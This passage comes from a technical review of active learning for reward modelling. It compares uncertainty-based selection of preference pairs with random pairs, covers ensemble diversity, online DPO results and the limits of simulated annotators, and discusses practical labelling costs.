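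Melikidze and colleagues suggest that random pairs work well for reward modelling because they are diverse. Comparisons chosen for their uncertainty can lack diversity, especially when a whole batch is selected before any labels are seen. If the ten most uncertain comparisons are near-copies of one question, the first label removes much of the uncertainty about the other nine. Melo and colleagues (2024) address this problem with a method for choosing from an existing pool. According to Liu and colleagues, the method combines epistemic uncertainty with an entropy term, used here to make the selected examples more diverse.

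### Why the early test failed

Gleave and Irving's algorithm drew 16 existing comparisons and picked one to label. Later methods had far more pairs to choose from, so at least one was more likely to be unusually informative. Sixteen responses to a prompt form 120 pairs, and the 100 responses that Dwaracherla and colleagues used form 4,950. If the policy is also learning, new labels cover the kinds of responses it now produces, while the responses in a fixed pool stay the same.

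The members of the early ensembles may also have been too similar, as Gleave and Irving suspected. To keep members varied, later ensembles use prior networks or penalties that anchor each head to its random starting weights. But the ensemble in ActiveUltraFeedback had such a penalty and 435 pairs to choose from for each prompt, and infomax still didn't clearly beat random pairs at reward modelling.

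How each study measured success may explain part of the difference. Gleave and Irving tested how well the reward model predicted preferences between existing summaries. The studies with the clearest gains from uncertainty measured how often an annotator preferred the final responses, and in their main experiments the same simulator provided the training labels and judged those responses. A selection rule that concentrates on promising responses can do well on that test while barely improving the reward model's average accuracy. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

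Active selection does not guarantee a gain in online training either. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with active preference learning (APL) in online DPO. It tested policies of up to 7 billion parameters, with judges ranging from a small DeBERTa model to GPT-5, and found no consistent advantage for APL, which took about 20 times as long per update. The main exception was Gemma 2B trained for harmlessness, where random selection sometimes caused general ability to collapse. With one judge, average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points under random selection and stayed level under APL.

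APL picks the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. Neither quantity measures epistemic uncertainty. High entropy may only mean a prompt has many good answers, and a large difference means the policy already has a clear preference. The result is therefore evidence against APL's selection rule, but not against ensemble disagreement. Liu and colleagues had also found that APL's early advantage over random pairs disappeared as the policy grew. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern policy's own responses are already informative enough for random selection to work well, which could also limit the gain from better rules.

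### Simulated annotators and real ones

In all these experiments with new responses, a reward model or language model replaced the human annotator. Dwaracherla, Asghari and their colleagues used simulators that, like the gold reward models in earlier sections, are larger than the models being trained. The simulators choose between responses at random according to Bradley-Terry probabilities, but their preferences stay fixed over time, and they don't reproduce the errors people make when they are tired or misread a question.

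People may also find the most informative comparisons harder to judge. Selection rules tend to avoid near-duplicates and obvious choices, which leaves more pairs of long answers that differ in several ways. If such a pair takes a person three times as long to judge, a tenfold reduction in labels becomes roughly a threefold reduction in time. More errors or disagreement on these pairs would shrink the benefit further. These studies simulated the labels and counted each one equally, so they could not measure this added difficulty.

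Speed is another practical problem. Asghari and colleagues updated both models after every 64 labels, which a simulator provided almost instantly. With human annotators, training would have to pause for each batch or continue while people labeled the pairs. If it continued, the chosen pairs would reflect an older policy and an older estimate of uncertainty.

Infomax also tends to miss errors that all the ensemble members share. If every member confidently prefers a padded answer to a concise one, the variance is close to zero and infomax will rarely select that pair. Random selection would include some of these pairs, and annotators who preferred the concise answer could then correct the bias. A developer could therefore reserve part of the labelling budget for random pairs, but none of these studies tested how large that part should be.
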